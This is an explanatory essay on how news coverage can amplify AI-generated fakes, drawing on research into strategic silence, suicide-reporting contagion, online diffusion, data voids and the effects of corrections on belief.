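# Reporting AI-Generated Deception Without Amplifying It

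## Why reporting a deception can spread it

In the study of media manipulation, amplification is any increase in a deception's audience, credibility or imitation that results from someone else's attention to it, even critical attention. A newspaper can amplify a fake video by debunking it, and a researcher can amplify a scam by explaining how it works. Journalists have argued over this problem for about a century, mostly in connection with extremists and suicide.

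Suppose a reader sends a regional newspaper a video in which a candidate for mayor appears to admit taking a bribe. The candidate denies it, a forensic specialist concludes that the clip was generated with AI, and the only public copy has a few hundred views. If the paper runs a story, most of its readers will first learn of the allegation from the correction, and the clip's maker will reach people they could not have reached alone. If the paper holds the story, the clip may spread just before the election with no published correction. The editors therefore still face a difficult decision about whether to publish, even though they know the video is fake.

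Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text generated or materially altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic media that deceptively depicts or impersonates a real person. A cheapfake deceives without AI, through ordinary editing or a false label, such as slowing down a recording so that the speaker sounds drunk or posting old footage as today's news. The newspaper would face the same choice if someone had spliced the candidate's confession together from two genuine interviews.

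Researchers and the people who maintain AI incident databases share this problem with journalists. Researchers who find a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model produce what its safeguards should prevent, must publish enough for others to check and fix the flaw, but each added detail also helps people who want to copy the jailbreak. Incident databases record specific cases of alleged harm or near harm involving AI systems. Their entries need enough detail to be useful, but a permanent, searchable entry can help people find a fake long after its first audience has moved on. In all of these settings, attention can bring a deception new viewers, lend it a trusted outlet's credibility, prompt people to search for it, teach its technique, or give its maker the reward they wanted.

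### Strategic silence

In *Stop the Presses?* (2019), the media scholars Donovan and boyd define strategic silence as the use of editorial discretion for the public good. They draw on two US cases, coverage of white violence and coverage of suicide, and argue that in both, news reports harm the public unless editors handle them strategically. They also argue that professional codes helped journalists handle these reports more responsibly.

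The story that advocates of restraint tell most often is the *New York World*'s exposé of the Ku Klux Klan. The series began in September 1921, when the Klan had only just started to recruit across the country, and ran on the front page for three weeks. The historian Felix Harcourt told WNYC Studios that by some estimates it raised the paper's circulation by more than 100,000, while the Klan gained hundreds of thousands of members. Some readers reportedly joined using a membership form they cut out of the *World*, which had printed it as evidence.

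The historian Kneebone (2015) disputes this usual account. He argues that the series, which nearly two dozen other newspapers carried, aroused opposition to the Klan, gave other critics arguments that they took up, and pushed the organisation away from vigilantism and towards politics. The two accounts are partly compatible, since the same articles can recruit some readers and strengthen others' opposition. No one can observe how large the Klan would have grown if the *World* had printed nothing.

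Black newspapers of the 1920s disagreed about the same problem. Some editors favoured what they called "dignified silence" and denied the Klan any publicity. Others wanted an active campaign. Harcourt gives the example of the *Pittsburgh Courier*, which passed over a popular Klan day at the Texas State Fair and reported instead on Klan rallies that ended in riots. Its editors chose which true facts about the Klan to make prominent.

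Jewish organisations took up the silent version after the Second World War and called it quarantine. In *When Hate Came to Town*, the historian Powell (1997) describes its hardest test, which came from George Lincoln Rockwell, who founded the American Nazi Party in 1959. The party probably never had 3,000 members, and its hard core numbered about 30. Rockwell understood the quarantine and tried to break it by being so provocative that Jewish groups would have to notice him. When his uniformed followers picketed the film *Exodus*, riots broke out in Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia, and the party got enormous publicity for its size. In May 1961 he announced that he was coming to New Orleans. The local committee of the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, met on a Monday evening, and by noon the next day its members had contacted the city's three television stations,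 ten radio stations and three daily newspapers.

The city's Holocaust survivors, around 50 families, rejected the policy. They felt an obligation to bear witness, and ignoring men in swastika armbands conflicted with that obligation. Quarantine therefore placed a burden on the people Rockwell was attacking, and it could fail whenever some of them refused to accept it.

*When you see me on the news, you'll know who I am* (Nieman Reports, 2019) cites Donovan and boyd as saying that the party recruited more members in areas where local newspapers covered it than in places where Jewish groups had talked editors out of doing so. This comparison is better evidence than the *World* story, but it is still weak, because cities where Jewish groups could persuade editors may have been harder places for Nazis to recruit for other reasons.

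When only some news organisations ignore a story, coverage by the others can easily push them to report it. In 2010 a Florida pastor with a congregation of no more than fifty threatened to burn the Qur'an. Most large news organisations ignored him at first, but bloggers and smaller outlets covered him, which put pressure on the rest. Eventually senior politicians were answering him in public. He called off the burning and the attention faded. In March 2011 he went ahead, the press covered it widely, and at least 12 people died in the protests that followed in Afghanistan.

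The pastor's story comes from *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism* (boyd, 2018), a talk to American online journalists. boyd and Donovan had stressed the word "strategic" in "strategic silence", but journalists were outraged by the word "silence". One newspaper publisher told boyd that the Pentagon regularly asked him not to publish things and that the public needed to hear them anyway. She agreed, but pointed out that in such cases he would have called his lawyers and weighed every sentence. She complained that editors rarely take comparable care over stories that serve a manipulator. She and Donovan therefore switched to "strategic amplification", which means deliberately choosing what to make prominent and how, instead of choosing only between publishing and silence. They ask the same of platform companies, because recommendation and search algorithms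 now do part of an editor's work.

Erik Wemple, a media critic at the *Washington Post*, told Nieman Reports that withholding an untrue statement by a nationally important person, or information about a mass shooter, begins to conflict with the public's right to know. The filmmaker Errol Morris asked who would have the authority to decide. Tom Teves, whose son died in the 2012 cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado, responds by pointing to what newsrooms already do. The *New York Times* led a media blackout when the Taliban kidnapped its correspondent David Rohde, and Teves asks why editors will not show the same restraint for other people's children. His example does not answer Morris's question, but it shows that withholding news has a precedent in journalism.

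### Help and harm in the same story

*The Oxygen of Amplification* (Phillips, 2018) is the fullest account of how reporters experience the dilemma. Whitney Phillips, a scholar of online trolling, interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news business about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theories and white nationalists during and after the 2016 US presidential election.

Many of the younger reporters she interviewed had grown up around the message board 4chan and its jokes. They tended to treat far-right memes as funny and bizarre, and assumed that much of the content was ironic. Older reporters, and reporters who belonged to the groups under attack, tended to take the same posts literally and report them urgently. Both kinds of coverage made the far right more visible, and the extremists enjoyed the confusion between the two. A hostile or mocking tone evidently does little to keep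 coverage from amplifying its subject. Harcourt similarly observes that cartoonists and humorists lampooned the Klan in the 1920s without much effect on its membership.

Every reporter Phillips interviewed acknowledged the danger of publicising such material, but every one also worried deeply about not publicising it. They said that a story makes its subjects bigger than they would otherwise have been, can lend credence to a false narrative, and makes others more likely to use the same tactics. But if they don't report it, worse information may fill the gap, a less knowledgeable reporter may get there first, the public loses a chance to learn, and the problem does not go away.

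An accurate article about a harassment campaign can warn readers and vindicate the target while also advertising the campaign's methods. An editor can therefore know that the story is true and important without knowing whether publishing it will do more good than harm.

Individual reporters also do not freely decide what to cover. Phillips describes newsrooms in which traffic figures influence which stories run, junior staff and freelancers work to quotas, and editors expect reporters to cover whatever other outlets are covering. Because of that last expectation, a paper that holds back a story does so only until a competitor publishes it.

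Interviews like these can show what journalists saw and feared, but they can't measure how much a given story amplified anything. Phillips advises reporters to treat violent online antagonism as inherently contagious, like suicide, mass shootings and terrorism. Research on whether mass shootings are contagious is divided. A 2015 study led by Sherry Towers of Arizona State University found that high-profile mass killings with firearms provoke imitation soon afterwards. Later work led by the criminologist Adam Lankford did not find this short-term effect, though some killers may have imitated others over a longer period. Researchers have studied suicide contagion much more extensively.

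### The evidence from suicide reporting

Researchers call media-related imitation of suicide the Werther effect, after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. It includes only studies that compared deaths by suicide before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. Of 8,823 references, 31 studies qualified. They covered 1947 to 2016 and came from Asia, Europe, North America and Australia. The main analyses use the 20 studies with a moderate risk of bias and exclude the 11 with a serious risk.

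Each analysis produces a rate ratio, which is the suicide rate after the coverage divided by the rate researchers would otherwise expect. A ratio of 1.13 means 13% more deaths than expected.

| Coverage | Outcome | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Median follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity's death by suicide | All suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| A celebrity's death, with the method reported | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
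| One additional article on suicide of any kind | All suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

Three mechanisms might explain the increases. Readers may identify with the dead person, coverage may make suicide seem a normal response to difficulty, and details may bring a particular method to mind for someone already at risk. The data fit more than one of these. Suicides rose more after the deaths of entertainers (17%) than after those of other public figures (8%), as identification would predict, and the rise was larger still for the method the media had reported.

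Before-and-after comparisons cannot prove that the coverage caused the deaths, and the effect is probably somewhat smaller than the 13% estimate. The individual estimates varied a good deal, and their pattern gave some sign that studies with null results had gone unpublished. The estimate fell to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added the weaker studies, and also when they kept only one of three studies about the same actor, but it did not disappear in any of these checks.

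Across the five studies in the last row of the table, more articles about suicide did not bring a detectable increase in deaths. But those studies grouped all kinds of articles together over very short periods, so the average could hide a harmful subset. Reports of someone coping with a suicidal crisis may even prevent deaths. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who turns back from suicide.

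The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention have built their media advice on suicide around this distinction. Their 2023 guidelines contain 14 recommendations, none of which is to avoid reporting suicides. Journalists should say where people can find help, report stories of coping, and take particular care when covering celebrity suicides. They should not describe the method, give details of the place, make the suicide the top story, repeat the coverage unduly, or attribute the death to a single cause.

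*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries to find out whether such advice has any effect. Coverage improved in some respects after guidelines were released. The share of reports that left out the method rose by about a third, and the share that gave accurate information about suicide and its prevention rose by more than half. The researchers found no clear change in headlines, photographs or the prominence of stories.

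Only three of the studies counted deaths. Together they give a ratio of 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11, which is compatible with anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Austria, which issued guidelines in 1987, is the best evidence that better coverage saves lives. It had the largest fall in suicides of the three, most visibly in regions where the guidelines' developers worked closely with the media. The Canadian results were less favourable, and some journalists there had opposed the guidelines. Scotti Requena and colleagues, who wrote several of the studies themselves, conclude that the guidelines are unlikely to do harm but that their effect on deaths remains unsettled.

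### How far the comparison with fakes holds

The comparison with suicide reporting holds best for technique. In the suicide data, the largest increase is for the method that the media reported, and omitting the method is one of the few changes in coverage that guidelines have been shown to produce. A step-by-step account of a voice-cloning scam, or the exact wording of a jailbreak, helps imitators in much the same way, and most readers lose little without it. However, the 2020 meta-analysis excluded studies of newly emerging suicide methods, which resemble a new way of misusing an AI model more than familiar methods do. Other studies have linked detailed coverage to the spread of previously rare methods, so the effect may be larger for new methods than the meta-analysis found.

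The lesson about manner and volume probably applies to fakes too. If the harm comes from particular features of a report, an editor can cover fakes often without helping their makers much.

A person in crisis who identifies with a dead actor is not calculating anything, but the maker of a fake often is. He may want the coverage for its own sake, in which case even a scathing article helps him. In this respect Rockwell, who openly planned to provoke the press into noticing him, is the closer parallel. Unfortunately, the careful measurements concern suicide, which is less like fakery. The history of extremist publicity rests on a disputed newspaper series and a rough comparison between places.

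Silence also does more harm when the subject is a deception. Not knowing how a celebrity died has no practical consequence for a reader, but someone who has never heard of cloned voices is easier to defraud with one. A fake also contains a false claim, often about a living person who may want it corrected, and if nobody reports on it, the claim goes uncorrected for everyone who has already seen it.

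Editors had more control over suicide news than they will ever have over a fake already circulating online. Collective restraint is still possible. After the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, an analysis of 6,337 news stories found that only 14% of US publications named the gunman and almost none linked to his manifesto. But restraint limits only what news organisations add, and a fake can spread on a social platform without them.

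Finally, every country in the 2020 meta-analysis records its suicides, so researchers can detect a 13% rise if the data cover a long enough period. Nobody keeps a comparable register of people who have believed a fake video or copied a scam, so researchers have to use platform data and experiments to estimate how much coverage adds to a deception.

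## How fakes spread and what news coverage adds

News coverage can amplify a fake in five ways. The invented video of a mayoral candidate admitting to a bribe can illustrate each one.

- *Reach*: coverage brings the fake to people who would not otherwise have come across it. Most of the regional newspaper's readers learn of the bribery allegation from the paper's own correction.
- *Credibility*: attention from a trusted outlet makes the fake look important or plausible. A voter who scrolled past the clip online starts to wonder about it when the evening news gives it two minutes.
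- *Search*: coverage gives people a name or phrase to look up. Viewers type the candidate's name and "bribe video" into YouTube and find the clip.
- *Instruction*: coverage teaches the technique. A feature explains step by step how the forger cloned the candidate's voice, and a reader uses the same steps to defraud a pensioner.
- *Reward*: coverage gives the maker what he wanted. The forger hoped the candidate would spend the last week of the campaign denying a bribe, and after the headlines she has to.

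An editor who leaves out the forger's method avoids teaching it to readers, but this does not reduce how many of them see the fake for the first time through the story. That added reach is the easiest effect of coverage to measure, because platforms count views and reposts.

### Broadcasts and chains

A post can quickly become popular because many people each pass it to a few others, or equally popular because one account with millions of followers shares it. People usually say the post has "gone viral" in both cases, although the metaphor implies the first. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, proposed a measure that tells these two patterns apart.

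They draw a tree for each post. The account that introduced the post is the root, and a line joins every later sharer to the account they got it from. The distance between two accounts is the number of lines on the path between them. Structural virality is the mean distance between all pairs of accounts in the tree. For a tree T with n accounts, where d(i, j) is the distance between accounts i and j:

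ν(T) = [sum of d(i, j) over all i and j] ÷ [n(n − 1)]

The sum counts each pair twice, and so does n(n − 1), so the result is an ordinary average.

Suppose one account posts a fake and ten others share it directly from that account. The 11 accounts form 55 pairs. In ten of them, the original poster is one step from a sharer. The other 45 are pairs of sharers, who are two steps apart because they are connected through the poster. The distances add up to 10 + 90 = 100, so the score, which is the average distance, is 100 ÷ 55, or about 1.8. If the same 11 accounts instead pass the fake along a single chain, each getting it from the one before, the distances range from one step between neighbours to ten between the two ends. They add up to 220, so the score is 220 ÷ 55 = 4.0.

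The gap widens with size. For 1,001 accounts, a single broadcast still scores just under 2, while a chain scores 334.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about a billion cases in which someone introduced a link to a news story, video, picture or petition on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. Every ten introductions led to three further shares on average, and only about one in 4,000 produced a tree of 100 accounts or more. The researchers then looked at the 219,855 trees that reached that size.

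Even images and videos with 10,000 reposts or more spread mostly by broadcast, with a median structural virality below 3. The popularity of an image or video had essentially no correlation with its structural virality. News stories became somewhat more chain-like as they grew, and petitions had a median score between 7 and 8, perhaps because few accounts with huge followings promote them. Goel and colleagues concluded that if any one feature goes consistently with popularity, it is the size of the largest single broadcast.

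One repeat by a large account or outlet often matters more than many small shares. Suppose the newspaper in the mayoral example has 200,000 followers online. It would take shares from nearly 700 accounts with 300 followers each to put the clip in front of as many people, even if none of their followers overlapped. In practice friends follow each other, so the small shares reach fewer people than the total suggests. For the same reason, *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), a study of election rumours on Truth Social, treats summed follower counts as an upper bound on a post's audience.

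The score does not depend on where the tree starts, which is a weakness when studying amplification. Suppose an obscure account posts the fake, a newspaper picks it up, and nine readers share it from the newspaper. The tree has the same shape as the single broadcast above and also scores 1.8, although here the newspaper amplified someone else's post. *Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) makes this objection in general form and proposes an alternative that accounts for the root. To estimate what coverage added, a researcher therefore needs to know when the large account joined as well as the shape of the finished tree.

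Today's platforms also differ from Twitter in 2012. Recommendation feeds now show people posts from accounts they do not follow, so an algorithm can spread a post widely without help from a newspaper or celebrity. Still, most posts stop spreading quickly. If fakes spread like other posts, a clip with a few hundred views will probably stay obscure unless someone with a large audience shares or covers it.

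### How far AI-generated fakes travel

The best-known study of false news on a platform, published in *Science* in 2018, predates today's image and video generators. Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral studied about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Fact-checkers had ruled on every rumour, and the false ones spread faster and reached more people than the true ones.

The data cannot show that lies in general spread faster than the truth, though many later writers have read them that way. Fact-checkers rarely check a true story unless somebody doubts it, so the sample leaves out nearly all ordinary accurate reporting. In 2021 Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data and found that false cascades were larger, but that true and false cascades of the same size had almost the same shape.

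In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) asked whether AI-generated misinformation spreads further than other misinformation. Their sample covers January 2023 to January 2025 and contains 82,076 posts on X that users had marked as misleading through Community Notes. In this system, volunteers write corrections and X displays those that raters with differing views find helpful. An AI model identified 6,024 posts (7.3%) whose notes mentioned AI-generated content, and human coders checked a sample of its labels.

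The AI-generated posts got 15.9% more reposts, 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more impressions (the number of times X displayed a post) after the researchers adjusted for topic, tone, type of media, month, and the account's size, age and verification. These advantages are modest, and because the data are observational, something the researchers did not measure could explain part of them.

The sample also consists of posts that drew attention, because a fake that nobody notices does not get a note. The 82,076 posts drew more than 168 billion impressions, or about two million each on average. The same caution applies to the finding that the AI-generated posts came from smaller accounts than the other posts did. Those accounts still had nearly 600,000 followers on average, though a few very large accounts probably inflate that figure.

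*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) examined ordinary political posts and found much less to worry about. It covered 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week around Canada's April 2025 federal election. An automatic detector flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-generated. On X the share was 7.9%, but those posts received only 0.5% of all views, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The accounts that posted the most AI-generated images mostly had small followings.

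The researchers call all of these images deepfakes, although about half were harmless jokes, illustrations or pictures with no political content. The detector missed roughly a fifth of the fakes in a test set, so the true share is probably a little higher. *Synthetic Politics* (2025), by Chen, Ye and colleagues, estimates that about 12% of images in posts on X about the 2024 US presidential election were AI-generated. There too, a tenth of the users who spread AI-generated images accounted for 80% of them.

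These results are compatible because most AI-generated political images get little attention, while those that spread widely enough to be corrected get somewhat more attention than other corrected posts.

Studies differ on whether convincing fakes spread further. In the Canadian data, fabricated images that looked like real events or news photographs were uncommon but drew more views than most other political categories. Drolsbach and colleagues found that, among corrected posts, the more believable ones received fewer likes and impressions. The two studies did not measure quite the same thing. Drolsbach and colleagues used an AI model to judge the believability of the whole post, including its text, while the Canadian category was based on whether an image mimicked a realistic scene. Editors should not assume that an obviously artificial clip will reach few people.

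Some networks reach very large audiences without help from the press. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (DFRLab, 2026) describes one that used synthetic presenters, invented headlines and AI-written scripts about Russia's war in Ukraine. The American fact-checker PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mostly post AI-generated videos of US service members, often in tears, during the Iran war. The videos had 29.6 million views in total, but average views ranged from 628 on one account to 466,192 on another.

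Platforms pay creators for attention. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of what people mean by "AI slop", creators could qualify for TikTok's rewards programme in August 2026 with 100,000 views in 30 days. A newspaper can multiply the audience of an obscure clip many times over, but it can add almost no reach to a network that already has two billion views.

Fakes also borrow subjects from the news. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 pieces of content, all possibly or certainly made with AI, that the British charity Full Fact checked between January 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 71 involved politics. Typical examples were invented announcements by the prime minister of new fines, charges or limits on personal freedom, at a time when the cost of living was already in the news. Apart from some conspiracy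 theories, the themes closely followed people and events in mainstream coverage.

Full Fact chooses claims partly because they relate to the news, so its selection partly explains the correlation. But creators who earn money from views also have reason to pick topics people are already following. The researchers judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim.

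### News outlets as carriers

Tsfati, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2020), in *Causes and consequences of mainstream media dissemination of fake news*, reviewed the research on how false stories get from obscure websites to the general public. They use "fake news" to mean invented stories that imitate journalism. They argue that mainstream outlets probably amplify these stories significantly, usually while trying to correct them.

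Few people visit the websites that publish fake news. In 2017, none of 300 false-news sites in France and Italy reached more than 3.5% of the online population in an average month, and most reached less than 1%. On Twitter during the 2016 US election, 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposure to fake news stories. Yet well over 1% of the public had heard of and believed the most prominent stories. More than a third of American adults thought that "Pizzagate", a false story linking Hillary Clinton's campaign to a paedophile ring, was probably or definitely true, and only 29% were sure that it was false. If so few people saw the original stories, most of those who knew of them must have heard about them elsewhere, probably from news outlets, which have the largest audiences.

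Tsfati and colleagues call this evidence circumstantial, since nobody had measured how many people met a false story through mainstream coverage. People could also have heard the stories from politicians, partisan media or conversation. Surveys also exaggerate how far stories spread. In one study, many respondents remembered seeing "placebo" headlines that the researchers had made up. Twelve large American outlets had covered the Pizzagate story only 34 times before a man fired a gun in the pizzeria at its centre in December 2016. They covered it hundreds of times afterwards, when the shooting had made it hard to ignore. The case is therefore weak evidence that debunking alone made the story famous.

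The review is more convincing on why journalists cover fakes. They see correcting falsehoods as part of their job, and it lets them show how their work differs from invented news. False stories also tend to be surprising, negative and about famous people, qualities editors look for. Newsrooms employ people to watch social media, so they are likely to notice a fake that is gaining attention.

Professional codes have traditionally ruled out printing unconfirmed rumours, because few people have heard them and a correction would spread them. Journalists make an exception for online fakes because they assume everyone has already seen them, but the Canadian figures suggest this is wrong for most AI-generated images.

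Later research has traced how topics move from social media into the news. In one study introduced by Fürst, Muhle and Porlezza (2025) in *Journalism in the Hybrid Media System*, Muhle and Bock followed the hashtag #LaschetLacht ("Laschet laughs"), which mocked a gaffe by a leading candidate in Germany's 2021 federal election. Users deliberately pushed the gaffe into news coverage, hyperactive and automated accounts helped make it visible, and established media responded to the trend. The gaffe was real, but a few busy accounts can create the appearance of public interest around a fake just as easily. A reporter who takes a trend as proof that "everyone is talking about it" may then bring the fake to a wide audience for the first time.

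The influence varies over time. Another study in the same collection compared 77,798 Swiss news articles with 929,431 tweets about vaccination. News and Twitter attention matched closely during the Covid-19 pandemic but diverged before and after it. A fake that appears during a crisis may therefore reach the news faster than it would in an ordinary month.

Some rumours reach the news through a public figure. In WPSU's radio interview *Trolling the News in an Attention Economy*, Joan Donovan describes how anonymous trolls start a conspiracy theory that then "trades up the chain" to newsworthy people. Once a well-known person has repeated it, journalists report it because of who said it. Reporters may feel they have no choice, and in a sense they are right, because the public figure has already spread the rumour to a large audience.

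News agencies now do much of the correcting. In the same collection, Cazzamatta analysed 860 articles from the fact-checking units of Reuters, Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Presse-Agentur and EFE, and found that the vast majority dealt with rumours circulating on social media. Agencies supply text to other newsrooms, so a single check can appear in many outlets. This is useful when a rumour is already widespread, but when few people have seen it, each outlet that carries the check exposes its own audience to the rumour.

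News organisations also spread fakes by mistake. In September 2026 the *New York Post*'s account on X posted a mugshot of a woman arrested for shoplifting in Minnesota who supposedly resembled Jennifer Lopez. Someone had used AI to strengthen the resemblance, according to Lead Stories' *New York Post Used FAKE AI-Generated Mugshot Of Jennifer Lopez Lookalike* (2026), a fact-check whose writer obtained the real photograph. A month later, Axios used an AI-generated image to rebut a claim that a candidate had spoken in front of an upside-down American flag, according to Slager's opinion piece *Axios Whiffs as it Debunks Flag Claim with A.I. ‘Proof’* (2026). In such cases a synthetic image reaches the outlet's audience with the outlet's authority behind it and no warning.

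### Searches that coverage sets off

A news report also influences people indirectly, when they search for what they have just heard. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing uses the term "data void" for a search phrase that has few or no good results. Anyone who publishes material using that phrase can easily control what searchers find. The phrase may be a question that reputable writers have never thought worth answering, or a newly invented term.

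Manipulators exploit such voids in three steps, which boyd described in her talk on strategic amplification. They create a spectacle on social media so that news organisations will cover it. They attach phrases to it that, when searched, lead new audiences to their own material. When a platform bans them, they present themselves as martyrs, which brings more coverage and followers.

Her main example is "crisis actor", the conspiracy theorists' term for supposedly fake witnesses to mass shootings. After the Sandy Hook school shooting of 2012, a rumour spread that the massacre was a hoax. Over the following years, networks of online antagonists used each new tragedy to push the term towards the mainstream. They asked journalists from fake accounts whether the witnesses were really actors, defaced Wikipedia entries and tried to manipulate search suggestions. A journalist's denial put the phrase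 in front of a mass audience just as well as agreement would have, and the people most open to the idea were the least likely to trust the denial.

Searches for the term spiked once news outlets started to reject the claim. In the first days after the 2018 Parkland school shooting, people who searched for the term found blog posts and staged conversations that mocked the news media. In boyd's view, YouTube was especially vulnerable because it had less material than the web as a whole, news organisations had paid less attention to how their videos ranked there, and its recommendations led viewers from one video to the next.

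A ban can prompt the same kind of search. When several platforms removed a well-known conspiracy theorist in August 2018, news reports repeatedly named him and his channel, and thousands of people downloaded his app. boyd gives no figures for how many of them, or of the people who searched for "crisis actor", came to believe anything they found. A spike in searches shows curiosity, and some people search to find the correction.

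With an AI-generated fake, the phrase might come from news coverage rather than the forger, as with the newspaper's own headline in the mayoral example. Before the story, nobody had reason to search for the candidate's name with "bribe video", so the query had no reliable results. Afterwards, the results include the newspaper's correction, but on a video platform the clip may rank above it or be the only match. A clip with a few hundred views can then gain thousands from people who read an accurate article. The name of a tool for making fakes can become a search term in the same way.

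News coverage can fill a gap in search results or create one. Google and Bing rely heavily on news reports to fill such gaps on breaking topics, according to boyd. Trielli interviewed 18 US journalists and found that some tailor stories to Google searches while others resist the pressure to do so, according to a summary by Fürst and colleagues. If people are already searching for a fake, a story tailored to those searches gives them something better to find. If few people are searching for it, the same story can prompt more searches.

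Voids are largest when people want news and reliable reports have not yet arrived. In an analysis of AI-generated content in the Iran war, Brookings describes false content circulating during the lag between demand for credible information and its supply. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that people who used deepfakes largely kept them for moments when perceptions were changing fast, such as border skirmishes and the media blackouts that some countries impose before elections. The law requires news organisations to stay silent during a blackout, and a newsroom that holds back a story at such a moment leaves the search results to whoever has already posted.

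## What repeating and correcting a fake does to belief

A newspaper that introduces 200,000 readers to a fake does little damage if nearly all of them come away knowing that it is fake. That depends on whether they see the bare claim, a correction, the claim followed by a correction, or the fake itself with a warning attached. Psychologists have tested all of these and named four effects, which arguments about coverage often confuse with one another.

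The illusory truth effect is the tendency to find a claim more believable if you have encountered it before. A familiarity backfire effect occurs when a correction increases people's belief in a false claim by making it familiar. Continued influence means that people keep using a claim in their judgements after it has been corrected. The implied truth effect occurs when warnings on some false items lead people to assume that unmarked items have passed a check.

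### Repetition without a correction

In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) tested whether seeing a fabricated headline once makes it more believable. In one experiment, 949 people looked at 12 headlines laid out as Facebook posts, six real and six fabricated, and said whether they would share each one. A minute or so later they rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them new, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Fabricated headlines averaged 1.65 when they were new and 1.77 when people had seen them before. The number of participants who on average rated the fabricated headlines as accurate was 38 for new headlines and 73 for repeated ones.

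The shift was small, and most people rejected the headlines either way. But it appeared even when a headline went against the reader's politics, and in a further experiment with 940 people it lasted a week. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement takes less effort to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Repetition did not increase belief in statements that everyone knows to be false, such as "The earth is a perfect square", but a fabricated bribery confession is far more plausible than that.

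People can believe a false claim more strongly without changing what they intend to do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, seeing false anti-vaccine headlines several times instead of once raised their perceived accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation but did not change people's intentions to get vaccinated.

The effect of repeating a claim also depends on what readers are doing when they first see it. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports experiments in which some participants first rated headlines for interest and others rated them for truthfulness. Later, only those who had rated interest judged the headlines they had seen to be more accurate than new ones. A debunk makes readers think about truth from the start, so there is reason to expect it to do less harm than repetition alone.

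Half of the 949 participants saw the fabricated headlines with a tag reading "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". They still rated the tagged headlines as more accurate than new fabricated ones. But the tags had made them warier of every fabricated headline, including the new ones, so it is fairer to compare their ratings with those of participants who saw no tags. Averaged across headlines that did and did not suit the reader's politics, the tagged group rated the tagged headlines about 1.71 for accuracy, and the untagged group rated new fabricated headlines about 1.69. People therefore believed a headline they had seen with a tag about as much as one they had not seen.

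### Corrections that reach people new to the claim

Corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, according to Brendan Nyhan's *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021). The best-known fear about fact-checks is that they harden political convictions. In 2010, Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that strong conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction of George W. Bush's statements. Later studies did not reproduce this result, and Nyhan argues that other researchers and the media exaggerated how general it was.

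The risk that a correction will backfire by making a false claim more familiar matters more to an editor with an obscure clip, because most readers will first hear of the allegation from the correction. For years, guides for communicators advised repeating a myth as little as possible when correcting it. The only clear demonstration of the danger was an unpublished 2007 study of a leaflet on flu vaccine "myths vs. facts". Half an hour after reading the leaflet, people misremembered a substantial share of the myths as facts.

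Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tried to create the conditions most likely to produce the effect. Lewandowsky had co-written one of the guides that advised against repetition. Their three experiments, with 1,718 participants, used trivia that almost nobody had heard before. Some participants saw only a fact-check, which repeated the claim and added "FALSE" and a red cross but no explanation. A week later, when memory of the correction should have faded more than familiarity with the claim, the researchers measured belief on a scale from 0 to 10, using direct ratings of each claim and indirect questions that people would answer differently if they accepted it.

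In the first experiment, people who had seen the fact-check scored 5.40 on the indirect questions, against 5.06 for people who had seen nothing, which was a small backfire. The two groups' direct ratings were nearly the same (4.39 and 4.38). The second, larger experiment found no backfire on either measure, and in the third the fact-check lowered false belief on both. No backfire appeared even when participants had to memorise a complicated pattern of dots while reading the fact-checks. Pooling the indirect scores, Ecker and colleagues found the data about nine times more likely if the correction had no effect on newcomers than if it had one.

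Trivia is an easy test because nobody has a stake in it. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, used short news reports instead. One report said that a Tokyo football club had dropped its star winger, and the correction said that this was not because of a failed drug test. Some participants had already read the drug-test claim, while others saw it only in the correction. In an experiment with 604 people, the correction alone reduced reliance on the claim by about half a standard deviation immediately after reading. A week later, it neither reduced nor increased reliance on the claim.

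Denials backfired only when participants distrusted the source. When a city spokesperson denied that a stadium had caused a budget deficit, one participant wrote that the deficit was therefore "probably due to the sports arena". Such denials made people mention the false cause more often in their own words but did not change their answers on rating scales. Hardly anyone mentions a cause they have never heard of, so the number of written mentions could only go up. Still, the result fits ordinary experience. A mayoral candidate has an obvious motive to deny taking a bribe, so a newspaper that prints only her denial runs a greater risk of backfire than one that reports what an independent forensic specialist found.

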